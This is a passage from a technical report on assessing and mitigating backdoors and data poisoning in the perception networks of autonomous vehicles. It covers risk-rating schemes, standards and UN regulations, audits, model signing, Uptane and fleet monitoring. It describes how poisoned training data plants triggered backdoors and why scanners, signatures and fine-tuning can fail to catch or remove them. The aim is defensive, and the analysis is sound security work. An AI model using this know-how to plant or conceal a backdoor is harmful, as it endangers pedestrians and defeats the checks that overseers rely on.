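Under the points scheme, an attack has "high" feasibility only if it scores 13 points or fewer. An attack that takes an expert up to a month already scores 10. Needing restricted information about the product adds another 3, so the attack then stays in the "high" range only if the attacker has unlimited access and needs only standard equipment. A public dataset that anyone can edit and that the maker downloads without checking could meet those conditions. Data that the maker records with its own vehicles and labels itself probably would not,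 so medium or low feasibility seems more reasonable there.

*Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) ranks the attacks differently from Pavlitska and colleagues. It describes poisoning as more complex than altering the inputs to a trained network, because the network is still changing while the attacker tries to influence it. It also says that an attacker who controls part of the training data can plant a backdoor more easily than cause general damage.

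### What other assessments found

Fernández Llorca and colleagues grade the evidence for an attack by how close that evidence comes to a real car. At level I, researchers have shown the attack on the same type of algorithm but for an unrelated task, such as recognising faces. At level II, the task is relevant to driving. At level III, researchers have shown the attack on a test vehicle or similar platform, and at level IV it has affected a vehicle on the road.

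Five of the six entries in their selection of poisoning and backdoor attacks are at level II. The sixth, a lane detection backdoor tried on a small test vehicle, is at level III. They knew of no real incident. The levels measure evidence rather than danger, and an attacker could go straight to level IV without any published research.

*A qualitative AI security risk assessment of autonomous vehicles* (Grosse and Alahi, 2024), by two contributors to that study, reviews over 170 papers and rates attacks by "exposure" and severity. Because this exposure rating concerns attacks, it is not suitable for the exposure column of a HARA. The review calls for more research on training-time attacks and on whole vehicle systems. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, it is not a complete TARA.

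Ghosh and colleagues applied TARA to a vehicle's perception system in 2023, and Pavlitska and colleagues report that the scenarios included adversarial attacks on traffic signs. The 2023 analysis is closer to ISO/SAE 21434 than Grosse and Alahi's work, but a sign that fools an untampered network is a different threat from retraining. An assessor could reuse much of the impact rating, since the car misreads the sign in both cases, but would have to rate the attack feasibility again.

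The 2021 report by Dede and colleagues for the EU's cybersecurity agency (ENISA) and the Joint Research Centre covers a wider range of threats. It describes attack scenarios, illustrates one with a traffic sign system, and calls for systematic security validation of both models and data. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, it also recommends that makers regularly assess the security of their AI components throughout the components' lifecycle. For malicious retraining, this is more useful than a single rating before launch because each new set of weights gives an attacker another opportunity.

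The NIS Cooperation Group, which brings together the EU's member states, the European Commission and ENISA, has since rated the threat in *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026), which identifies 107 cybersecurity risks and 14 top risks. One of the top risks is that a hostile country changes an automated driving system during training so that it misreads the road in specific situations or acts as a weapon on command.

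National experts rated each top risk as critical in impact and medium in likelihood, the highest combination any risk received. They had no record of an attack aimed directly at a vehicle's onboard AI, but considered such attacks plausible and warned that one would be hard to prove or trace.

### Whether likelihood suits deliberate attacks

The NIS Cooperation Group rates the likelihood of an attack, while ISO/SAE 21434 calls for rating its feasibility. This difference reflects a dispute about whether anyone can sensibly estimate how likely a deliberate attack is.

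*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Bayesian Defense Graphs* (2019) uses the traditional formula,

$$\text{risk}=\text{likelihood}\times\text{impact}$$

and approximates the likelihood by the probability that an attack succeeds. Supporters of likelihood ratings can point out that makers have limited budgets and cannot treat every possible attack as equally urgent. *Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles* adds that an attack can succeed often in experiments and still pose little practical risk, because its cost or visibility puts attackers off. Someone who wants to injure pedestrians has simpler means than retraining a neural network, and a feasibility rating does not take this into account.

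The first argument against rating likelihood is the lack of data. Engineers can count how often a brake part fails, but nobody has a comparable count of malicious retraining, and such a count could miss hidden backdoors. Fernández Llorca and colleagues attribute the shortage of realistic threat models to the scarcity of real incidents, but they still want an assessment of likely threats before any audit.

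Unlike worn brake parts, attackers also react to defences. Suppose an assessor gives the supplier route and the update route a 1% chance each of a successful attack in a given year. Closing the supplier route would halve the total, from about 2% to 1%, if the attackers who used it gave up. If they switched to the update route and succeeded as often there, the total would stay at about 2%.

Feasibility ratings don't require guesses about motives, and engineers can check parts of them, for example by timing retraining in an experiment or using an access log to count the people who can change a release. The ratings still involve judgement, as the insider's 4 or 5 shows, and the ease of an attack is a rough guide to its likelihood. Feasibility has the firmer basis for choosing protections against malicious retraining. A maker dividing its budget between this threat and, say, stolen customer data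 also needs some view of who would attempt each, but should treat any precise percentage with suspicion.

### What the other standards require

No widely used vehicle standard deals specifically with maliciously retrained networks, but several cover parts of the problem. ISO 21448, which addresses hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle has broken, requires the maker to search for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour and to show that the remaining risk is acceptable, including in situations the maker has not anticipated. It leaves deliberate attacks to ISO/SAE 21434, so it does not cover a maliciously retrained network, even though the network's computer runs exactly as designed.

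ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, published in December 2024, applies specifically to AI in road vehicles and covers unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by errors or shortcomings in AI outputs. It describes the properties that a maker can use to argue that an AI system carries no unreasonable risk. The final draft from August 2024 has a chapter on data, which an assessor can use to ask where the training images came from and who could alter them. The document is a "publicly available specification", which needs less agreement than an international standard, and ISO has listed it for revision since February 2026.

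UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. Pavlitska and colleagues note that the standard explicitly covers the vulnerability of neural networks to adversarial inputs and requires rigorous justification for safety claims. A maker that relies on its network's test accuracy would therefore have to justify assuming that the tested network is the one in the car and that nobody has trained it to pass the tests despite being unsafe.

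### UN rules on cybersecurity and updates

Standards like these are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. UN Regulations 155 and 156 are binding in countries that have adopted them, including those in the EU, but not in the United States.

Regulation 155 requires a maker to run a cybersecurity management system during development and after the vehicles are on the road. The maker has to assess risks, manage those that come from suppliers, monitor for attacks and respond to them. These duties therefore cover outsourced training and downloaded networks. But the regulation does not prescribe a test for backdoors, so an approval authority could accept a sound management process even if nobody had searched the network's weights for them.

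Regulation 156 requires a similar system for software updates, and authorities must reassess that system at least every three years. The maker has to identify each software version and keep data for checking its integrity. This makes it harder for an outsider to replace a weights file unnoticed, but it does little against an insider who changes the network before the maker records and signs it, because the tampered version will then pass the integrity check in every car.

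The NIS Cooperation Group likewise warns that a supplier under government pressure could use its legitimate access, including ordinary updates, to bypass many of the controls in Regulation 155. It recommends that the EU reduce its dependence on high-risk suppliers of decision-making systems and of control systems that can receive remote updates. The European Commission's *Toolbox to improve ICT supply chain security* (2026), published with the risk assessment in February, gives governments a common way to identify such suppliers.

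### Automated driving rules and the AI Act in late 2026

The UN's vehicle standards forum voted in June 2026 for the first global rules on fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists the main duties. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, prove that their virtual tests are credible, monitor vehicles in service and fit a recorder for safety-related data. The vehicles must drive at least as well as a competent human.

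The regulation was not yet in force in early December. UN News expected its entry into force to take about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to what it calls draft Regulation No. 185. If no more than a fifth of them object, the regulation takes effect when that period ends in late January 2027.

The forum also prepared a parallel Global Technical Regulation for countries that use a different approval system, such as the United States. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* explains that these countries may write it into their own law after adoption. The forum's vote alone therefore doesn't require a robotaxi company in Phoenix to comply.

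GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the new rules rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This approach could help with ordinary loss of accuracy, which monitoring should detect. Monitoring would have nothing to detect from a backdoor until someone used it, though the car's recorder might then help investigators reconstruct what the car had perceived.

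The EU has rules for fully driverless vehicles that cover testing, cybersecurity, data recording and incident reports. Its AI Act is more relevant to malicious retraining because Article 15 calls for high-risk AI to have measures against data poisoning and tampering with pre-trained components. These requirements do not apply directly to carmakers, but the EU has to take them into account when it writes its vehicle approval rules.

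The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk AI now start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date applies to AI built into regulated products, which include vehicles. The NIS Cooperation Group had given 2 August 2027 as the date for full implementation in vehicle approval, before the EU changed the timetable in July 2026. The duties cover a perception network only if it counts as a "safety component". Fernández Llorca and colleagues, who analysed the Act's 2021 draft, consider this classification intuitive for a driverless car but want lawmakers to define which systems qualify.

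### Proposals for auditing the network

The existing rules contain no specific test for tampered networks, so researchers have proposed audits. Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues set out 50 requirements in *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications*. Their team came from the German cybersecurity agency BSI, the car parts supplier ZF and the testing company TÜV Informationstechnik. They grade the requirements by ASIL, so a pedestrian detector at ASIL D would face the strictest version of each.

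They describe three of the requirements in detail and try them on a traffic sign network. The network's error must stay within an agreed worst case, the training and test data must be independent, and the maker must be able to explain the network's decisions. All three are "highly recommended" at every level from A to D.

Independent test data would defeat Liu, Ma and colleagues' trick of training a backdoored network on the public evaluation images. But none of the three requirements would reliably reveal a backdoor. The test data would probably not include its trigger, and an explanation of how the network recognises a stop sign without a trigger sticker would not show the sticker's effect.

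Fernández Llorca and colleagues propose auditing every production network for backdoors. An independent auditor would get confidential access to the weights and try several detection methods, since no single method is dependable. The auditor would keep the tests secret so that makers could not tune their networks to pass, and would repeat the audit after any significant change to the network or advance in attack methods.

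A company that regularly releases retrained networks could therefore need a new audit every few weeks, unless the auditor and the maker agree on which changes are significant. It is also unclear how an auditor would know that a backdoor test had worked. When testing adversarial examples, an auditor can make the disturbance stronger and check that the network fails more often. Fernández Llorca and colleagues found no similar guidelines for backdoor tests, so a test that finds no backdoor could mean either that the network has none or that the search was too poor to find it.

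## Choosing safeguards and judging what risk remains

Tests and audits cannot guarantee that a network has no backdoor, so a manufacturer needs safeguards at several stages, from collecting the training data to operating the vehicle. Some make the network harder to alter, and others limit the harm an altered network can do. Training needs protection first because a change there can reach the whole fleet.

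### Protecting the data and dividing the work

A signed history of the training data makes it hard to swap labels unnoticed. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from security agencies in four countries, recommends that makers sign the original data and that anyone who revises it sign the revision. The history goes into a database where staff can add entries but not change old ones.

Such a history does not show whether the data was trustworthy when it arrived. In the billboard attack from *Bait and Switch*, the maker's own cars would film the attacker's pictures, and its staff would sign the recordings. The history also takes up storage, since even a permanently cropped image becomes a new entry.

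Having one team train the network and another test and approve it protects against a lone insider, because nobody can both alter the network and approve it. This slows down every release, including urgent repairs, and a trainer can still plant a backdoor that the testers miss.

The NSA guidance calls for fresh verification whenever new data enters a model. For a perception network, this means repeating the class-by-class tests and the closed-loop scenarios after every retraining. These tests catch lost accuracy and class confusion, whether malicious or accidental, but they miss most backdoors. A maker that releases a new network every few weeks has to run them for each release.

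### Repeating the training

A customer can check an outside trainer by asking an auditor to repeat the training with the same data, settings and random choices, which should produce the same weights. But different types of GPU add numbers in different orders and round the results slightly differently, and these differences grow as training continues.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to remove these differences. The trainer calculates at higher precision than the finished network needs, rounds the intermediate results, and records which way it rounded wherever another GPU might round differently. The auditor then rounds the same way in those cases. The method produced identical weights on three types of GPU for ResNet-50, an image network with 23 million weights.

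If the weights don't match, the two sides compare fingerprints of the network versions saved during training. They start at the halfway point and keep halving the stretch in which the mismatch began. With 1,000 saved versions, they need about ten comparisons, since $\log_2 1000\approx 10$. A judge can then rerun that short stretch of training to see who is right.

The auditor has to repeat the whole training run, which roughly doubles the computation. A cryptographic proof of correct training would avoid this, but Srivastava and colleagues cite a recent proof system that took 22 minutes to prove a single training step on 16 images.

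Matching weights show that the trainer followed the agreed procedure on the agreed data. If that data contains poisoned images, the auditor will reproduce the backdoor exactly.

### Training that resists poisoned images

A maker that cannot trust all its images can make some kinds of poison less effective. Hapuarachchi and colleagues change the colours of the training images to counter the faint patterns that the error-minimising attack adds. Their program picks a change at random, such as greyscale or inverted colours, trains the network on the changed images and tests it on clean ones. If accuracy is too low, the program adds another changed copy of the dataset and trains again.

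Against the strongest version of the attack, this safeguard restored accuracy to 96.05% on German signs and 98.08% on Chinese ones. Adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered images and takes more computation, reached 91.52% and 96.04%.

The method needs some images that the maker knows to be clean, because without them there is no way to determine when to stop. The researchers did not test it against backdoors, and a sticker with a distinctive shape would probably still be recognisable in greyscale. Changing the colours could also make a network worse at reading traffic lights.

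### What a valid signature proves

After training, the maker can sign the network. A program computes a hash of each file, and the maker signs the list of hashes. Anyone who receives the files can recompute the hashes and compare them with the list. The practice is recent. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced an open-source tool for it in April 2025. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all its own models in its public catalogue since March 2025.

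Suppose an employee at the supplier plants a backdoor on Monday, and the release team signs the network on Tuesday without knowing about it. Every car then performs this check:

$$\text{Verify}\big(k_{pub},\,H(\Theta^{adv}),\,\sigma\big)=\text{valid},\qquad \sigma=\text{Sign}\big(k_{sec},\,H(\Theta^{adv})\big)$$

$H(\Theta^{adv})$ is the hash of the altered weights, $\sigma$ is the signature, and $k_{sec}$ and $k_{pub}$ are the maker's secret and public keys. The check succeeds because nobody has changed the file since Tuesday. The formula does not include the training data or the network's behaviour, so a valid signature proves who issued the network and that it is unchanged, but not that it was trained honestly. *Security by Design Issues in Autonomous Vehicles* (Higgins, Jha and colleagues, 2025) points out that someone who steals the secret key can sign malicious files that look genuine,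 in which case the signature does not prove who issued the network either.

A maker can narrow the gap by signing earlier and recording more. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends signing a network at the end of training as well as at publication, because an insider could alter it in between. A signed statement can also cover the data and process used to produce a network, or its score on a test. Google (2023) had already proposed adding signed build records to model signatures.

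*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system designed to stop an attacker from getting a legitimate signature on a tampered network. The system creates a signed record at every step from data preparation to deployment and runs the steps on isolated hardware that can prove what software it ran. Unplanned retraining would then leave a record or a visible gap. The records can't reveal poison in data that everyone accepted, and the design does not cover attacks on the isolated hardware. The paper reports tests on two language models, not on a perception network. It cites earlier work in which such hardware slowed language models by less than 10%.

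### Delivering the network with Uptane

Uptane is an open standard for vehicle software updates. It is designed to stop an attacker who captures one server and the keys stored there from installing malicious software on well-protected vehicle computers.

The maker runs two servers. The Image repository stores the software files with their signed hashes and sizes, and the maker keeps that repository's most important signing keys offline. The Director repository sends each vehicle a list of the files to install. It has to respond to vehicles automatically, so its keys are online and easier to steal.

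To start an update, the vehicle sends the Director a signed list of its installed software, and the Director replies with signed instructions. The vehicle's main update computer then fetches the matching description from the Image repository and checks that both servers give the same hash and size for the file. Finally, it checks the hash of the downloaded file. If anything differs, the vehicle keeps its old software.

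Small vehicle computers may check only the Director's signature. According to Uptane's deployment guide, an attacker who has the Director's key and access to the vehicle's internal network could install malicious software on these computers. A perception computer has enough processing power for the full check, which adds a few signatures and hashes to each update. Running two servers and keeping keys offline is the larger burden. A maker can also require several parties to sign the same file, so that the supplier cannot release a perception network alone.

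The scope of the Uptane standard explicitly excludes malware inside a trusted package and attacks on the systems that build it, so a vehicle will install a backdoored network if the maker has signed it. Uptane's developers have approved an addition called Scudo, which also requires signed records from each step of development.

### Checking the weights inside the vehicle

After delivery, an attacker can still change the network's weights, either in the file on the vehicle's disk or in the copy in working memory. Secure boot protects the file. The computer starts from code that nobody can rewrite, and each program checks the signature of the next before running it. The last check covers the weights, ideally just before the computer loads them into memory. Other checks can continue while the car drives.

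| Check | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check at start-up | A weights file altered on disk | Changes after loading, or before signing | Slower start-up |
| Repeated hash of the loaded weights | Overwritten weights and flipped bits | Altered calculation code, and errors between checks | Memory access and computing time |
| Marker images with known labels | Changes to weights or code that alter those labels | Very small changes | New reference labels for each release |
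| Error-correcting memory | Isolated flipped bits | Several flips close together, and deliberate overwriting | Some memory capacity or speed |

At 50 km/h, a car that checks the hash of its network's weights every ten seconds can travel up to 139 m before it detects a change. Checking every second reduces this to 14 m, which is less than the 23 m the car needs to stop. If a check fails, the computer can reload the network from disk. This corrects the flipped bits but doesn't remove the attacker's access, so they could be flipped again.

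The car should keep the reference hash in protected hardware on board. Higgins and colleagues point out that a car in a tunnel cannot compare its software with the maker's copy, and suggest making the software read-only while the connection is down.

### A second opinion on what is in the road

None of these checks finds a backdoor that was already in the network when the maker signed it. Other sources of information can still prevent a crash. For example, lidar can detect a pedestrian whom the camera network labels as background, provided the car brakes for the lidar detection alone. Higgins and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows how a car compares its sensors can feed it false data that matches across them, although this often requires compromising several sensors at once. Extra sensors also add cost and false alarms.

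A second camera network helps only if it does not have the same backdoor. Suppose an altered network misses a marked pedestrian 90% of the time, while an unaltered one misses 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, both miss the pedestrian 0.9% of the time. If both networks have the backdoor and each misses 90% of the time, both will miss the same pedestrian at least 80% of the time.

Two networks trained on the same poisoned data may well learn the same backdoor, because the false labels train both to respond to the trigger. Using networks of different designs offers little protection. When Dunnett and colleagues poisoned the training data of four differently designed detectors, each reported the attacker's label on more than 93% of traffic signs bearing the trigger. If all four were tested on the same signs, any two must have agreed on the false label for more than 86% of them.

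The second network therefore needs different training data, a different starting network and preferably a different trainer. This is expensive, and the maker also has to decide what the car does when the networks' outputs conflict. Braking whenever either network detects a pedestrian protects people best, but the car then brakes for false alarms from both.

### Checking labels against movement

A label can also conflict with how an object moves. Liu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Aware Spatiotemporal Consistency for Transferable Defense of Autonomous Driving Perception*, trained a program to estimate an object's class once from its appearance and once from its movement. It measures the disagreement as

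$$E=\sum_c P^{mov}_c\ln\frac{P^{mov}_c}{P^{app}_c}+\sum_c P^{app}_c\ln\frac{P^{app}_c}{P^{mov}_c}$$

where $P^{app}_c$ and $P^{mov}_c$ are the probabilities of class $c$ according to appearance and movement. If appearance gives "vehicle" 70% and "pedestrian" 30%, and movement gives the reverse, $E$ is about 0.68. The researchers set the threshold at 0.2, so the program would replace "vehicle" with "pedestrian".

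On one public driving dataset, the program corrected 92.1% of the labels that adversarial patches had changed, compared with 86.5% for an earlier method. It took 19 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 26 cm. It corrected 72.4% when the attackers knew how the check worked.

Malicious retraining could be harder to counter than these attacks, which left the network's weights unchanged, because it can also alter the detector's boxes and internal features that the program uses. If the network labels a pedestrian as background and draws no box, the program has no movement to check. Movement also can't distinguish a stop sign from a speed limit sign, since both stand still. The researchers chose the threshold to keep false alarms below 5%, which is far too many for the car to stop at each one.

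### Comparing the road with the training data

SafeML is a method that compares incoming data with the training data and treats a large difference as a sign that the network may be unreliable. One of its measures is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance:

$$D=\max_x\big|F_{train}(x)-F_{new}(x)\big|$$

$F_{train}(x)$ is the share of values in the training data that are no higher than $x$, and $F_{new}(x)$ is the same share for the new data. If 60% of the training pixels and 90% of the pixels from a night drive are darker than medium grey, $D$ is at least 0.3.

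In *Case study on the use of the SafeML approach*, Bergler, Tavakoli Kolagari and Lundqvist tested five such measures on street images with 23 object classes. Classes that differed more from the training data generally had lower accuracy. Accuracy for traffic barriers was 76%, against an average of 91%, probably because the class includes many different kinds of barrier. The method was too slow to use in a moving car, and the researchers had not yet determined how large a difference should raise an alarm.

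SafeML is better suited to detecting unfamiliar streets or new cameras than backdoors, because a trigger such as a small sticker changes very few pixels. If the attacker poisoned the training data, the trigger is also in the data SafeML treats as normal.

### Stopping safely

A monitor's alarm is useful only if the car has a safe response. A driverless car can slow down and stop, but the manoeuvre should depend as little as possible on the suspect network. Pulling over can itself do harm, as it did in the 2023 Cruise accident. Stopping in the lane avoids that danger, but the car could be hit from behind. An attacker who can set off the alarm could also use it to block roads.

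*A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (Pham and Xiong, 2020) notes that engineers may not be immediately available to recover a compromised vehicle. A stopped car therefore has to stay safe without them, and its computer should not start driving again just because a restart has cleared the alarm.

### Noticing a pattern across the fleet

One missed pedestrian looks like an ordinary error, but data from a whole fleet can reveal a pattern. Suppose camera and lidar normally disagree about a pedestrian once in 10,000 passes, but at one street corner they disagree five times in 100. The expected number there is 0.01, and the probability of five or more by chance is less than one in a billion. A statue or a reflection could also cause this pattern, so the maker still has to look at the images. If the errors occur with one software version rather than at one place, the release is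 the more likely cause.

The maker can also compare the software versions that vehicles report with those it meant to install. This exposes unauthorised versions but not a backdoor in an authorised release. Uptane's guide also warns that an attacker who has a vehicle computer's key can send false reports.

Once the maker suspects a network, it can take the fleet off the road or restrict where it drives while engineers investigate. Installing an older network takes preparation, because vehicles that follow Uptane normally reject software with a lower release number than the version they have. This rule stops an attacker who has captured the Director from bringing back old versions with known security holes. To restore an older network, staff have to give it a higher number using the offline keys, which are deliberately cumbersome to use. The maker should rehearse this before an emergency.

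Restoring an older network may not remove the backdoor, because the older network may be altered too. Suppose poisoned images entered the dataset in March, the maker released networks in February, April and June, and the first attack comes in July. Restoring the April network would keep the backdoor. The February network predates the poisoned images, but it could still have a backdoor if all three versions started from the same tampered download. A signed data history lets the maker find the last release before the change. Until the maker knows when the change happened, it can't be sure that an old version is clean. Even a clean old version brings back its own known faults, so the cars may have to drive more slowly or in fewer places.

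### Repairing an altered network

Fine-tuning on clean images is the simplest repair, but it is unreliable. The lane backdoor from Liao and colleagues (2025) and most of the traffic sign backdoors from Dunnett and colleagues (2026) still worked much of the time after fine-tuning.

A more targeted repair removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, since a backdoor may depend on them. This risks removing neurons that recognise real but rare objects. If a scanner has reconstructed the trigger, engineers can also add it to correctly labelled images and retrain the network to ignore it. But the reconstruction may be incomplete, and the network may have other backdoors.

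A repair that disables one known trigger therefore does not show that the network is clean. If the network has to recognise pedestrians, training it again from random weights on data with a traceable history is safer than repairing it, despite the cost.

### Deciding about the pedestrian threat

In the earlier example, a driverless car travels through a town at 50 km/h and labels pedestrians as background. The easiest attack was by an insider at the supplier, with 11 points for difficulty and a risk value of 5. Safeguards around the training reduce the insider's opportunity, which makes the attack harder under the points scheme. The new ratings are illustrative, like the original ones.

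| Safeguards against the insider | Window of opportunity | Total points | Attack feasibility | Risk value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Easy: 1 | 11 | High | 5 |
| Divided duties | Moderate: 4 | 14 | Medium | 4 |
| Divided duties and repeated training | Difficult: 10 | 20 | Low | 3 |

An outsider's alteration of a public training collection also had a risk value of 3, so the risk value for the threat as a whole is now 3. To lower it further, the maker has to make both the insider's attack and the poisoning of public data harder, for example by using only images it has recorded and checked itself.

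Lidar, a separate emergency brake and lower speeds reduce the impact instead. If the lidar makes the car react 20 m from the pedestrian, the car hits them at about 22 km/h rather than 50 km/h. A collision at that speed could still kill someone, so the impact rating should stay at severe. At 30 km/h, the same car needs only 10 m to stop and would avoid the collision. The maker can justify a lower impact rating only if the car stops in time wherever a person could plausibly step out.

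The maker's engineers can test whether the rest of the car prevents a collision when the camera network misses a pedestrian, even if they haven't found a backdoor. They make the network label every pedestrian as background, first in simulation and then on a track with dummies. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 independent encounters without a collision would show a failure rate below one in 1,000 for situations like those in the test.

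Even that rate would not make it safe to keep driving with a network known to be altered. If 3,000 cars each had to brake for one pedestrian a day and every camera network failed, one failure in 1,000 would mean about three collisions a day. If the maker could stop the fleet within an hour, the expected total would be about 0.13 collisions. A backdoor that needs a trigger would cause fewer failures, but the maker might take longer to notice them.

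The maker could reasonably accept the remaining risk if an independent auditor had reproduced the weights from data with a traceable history, the car had passed the forced-error test, and a drill had shown that the maker could stop the fleet within an hour. A clean result from a backdoor scanner would add some support but could not replace this evidence. If one network processes the camera, lidar and radar data together, forcing only the camera labels to be wrong proves little, because retraining could corrupt the response to every sensor. That car would need a separately developed emergency brake before the maker could accept the risk of letting it drive without a human.
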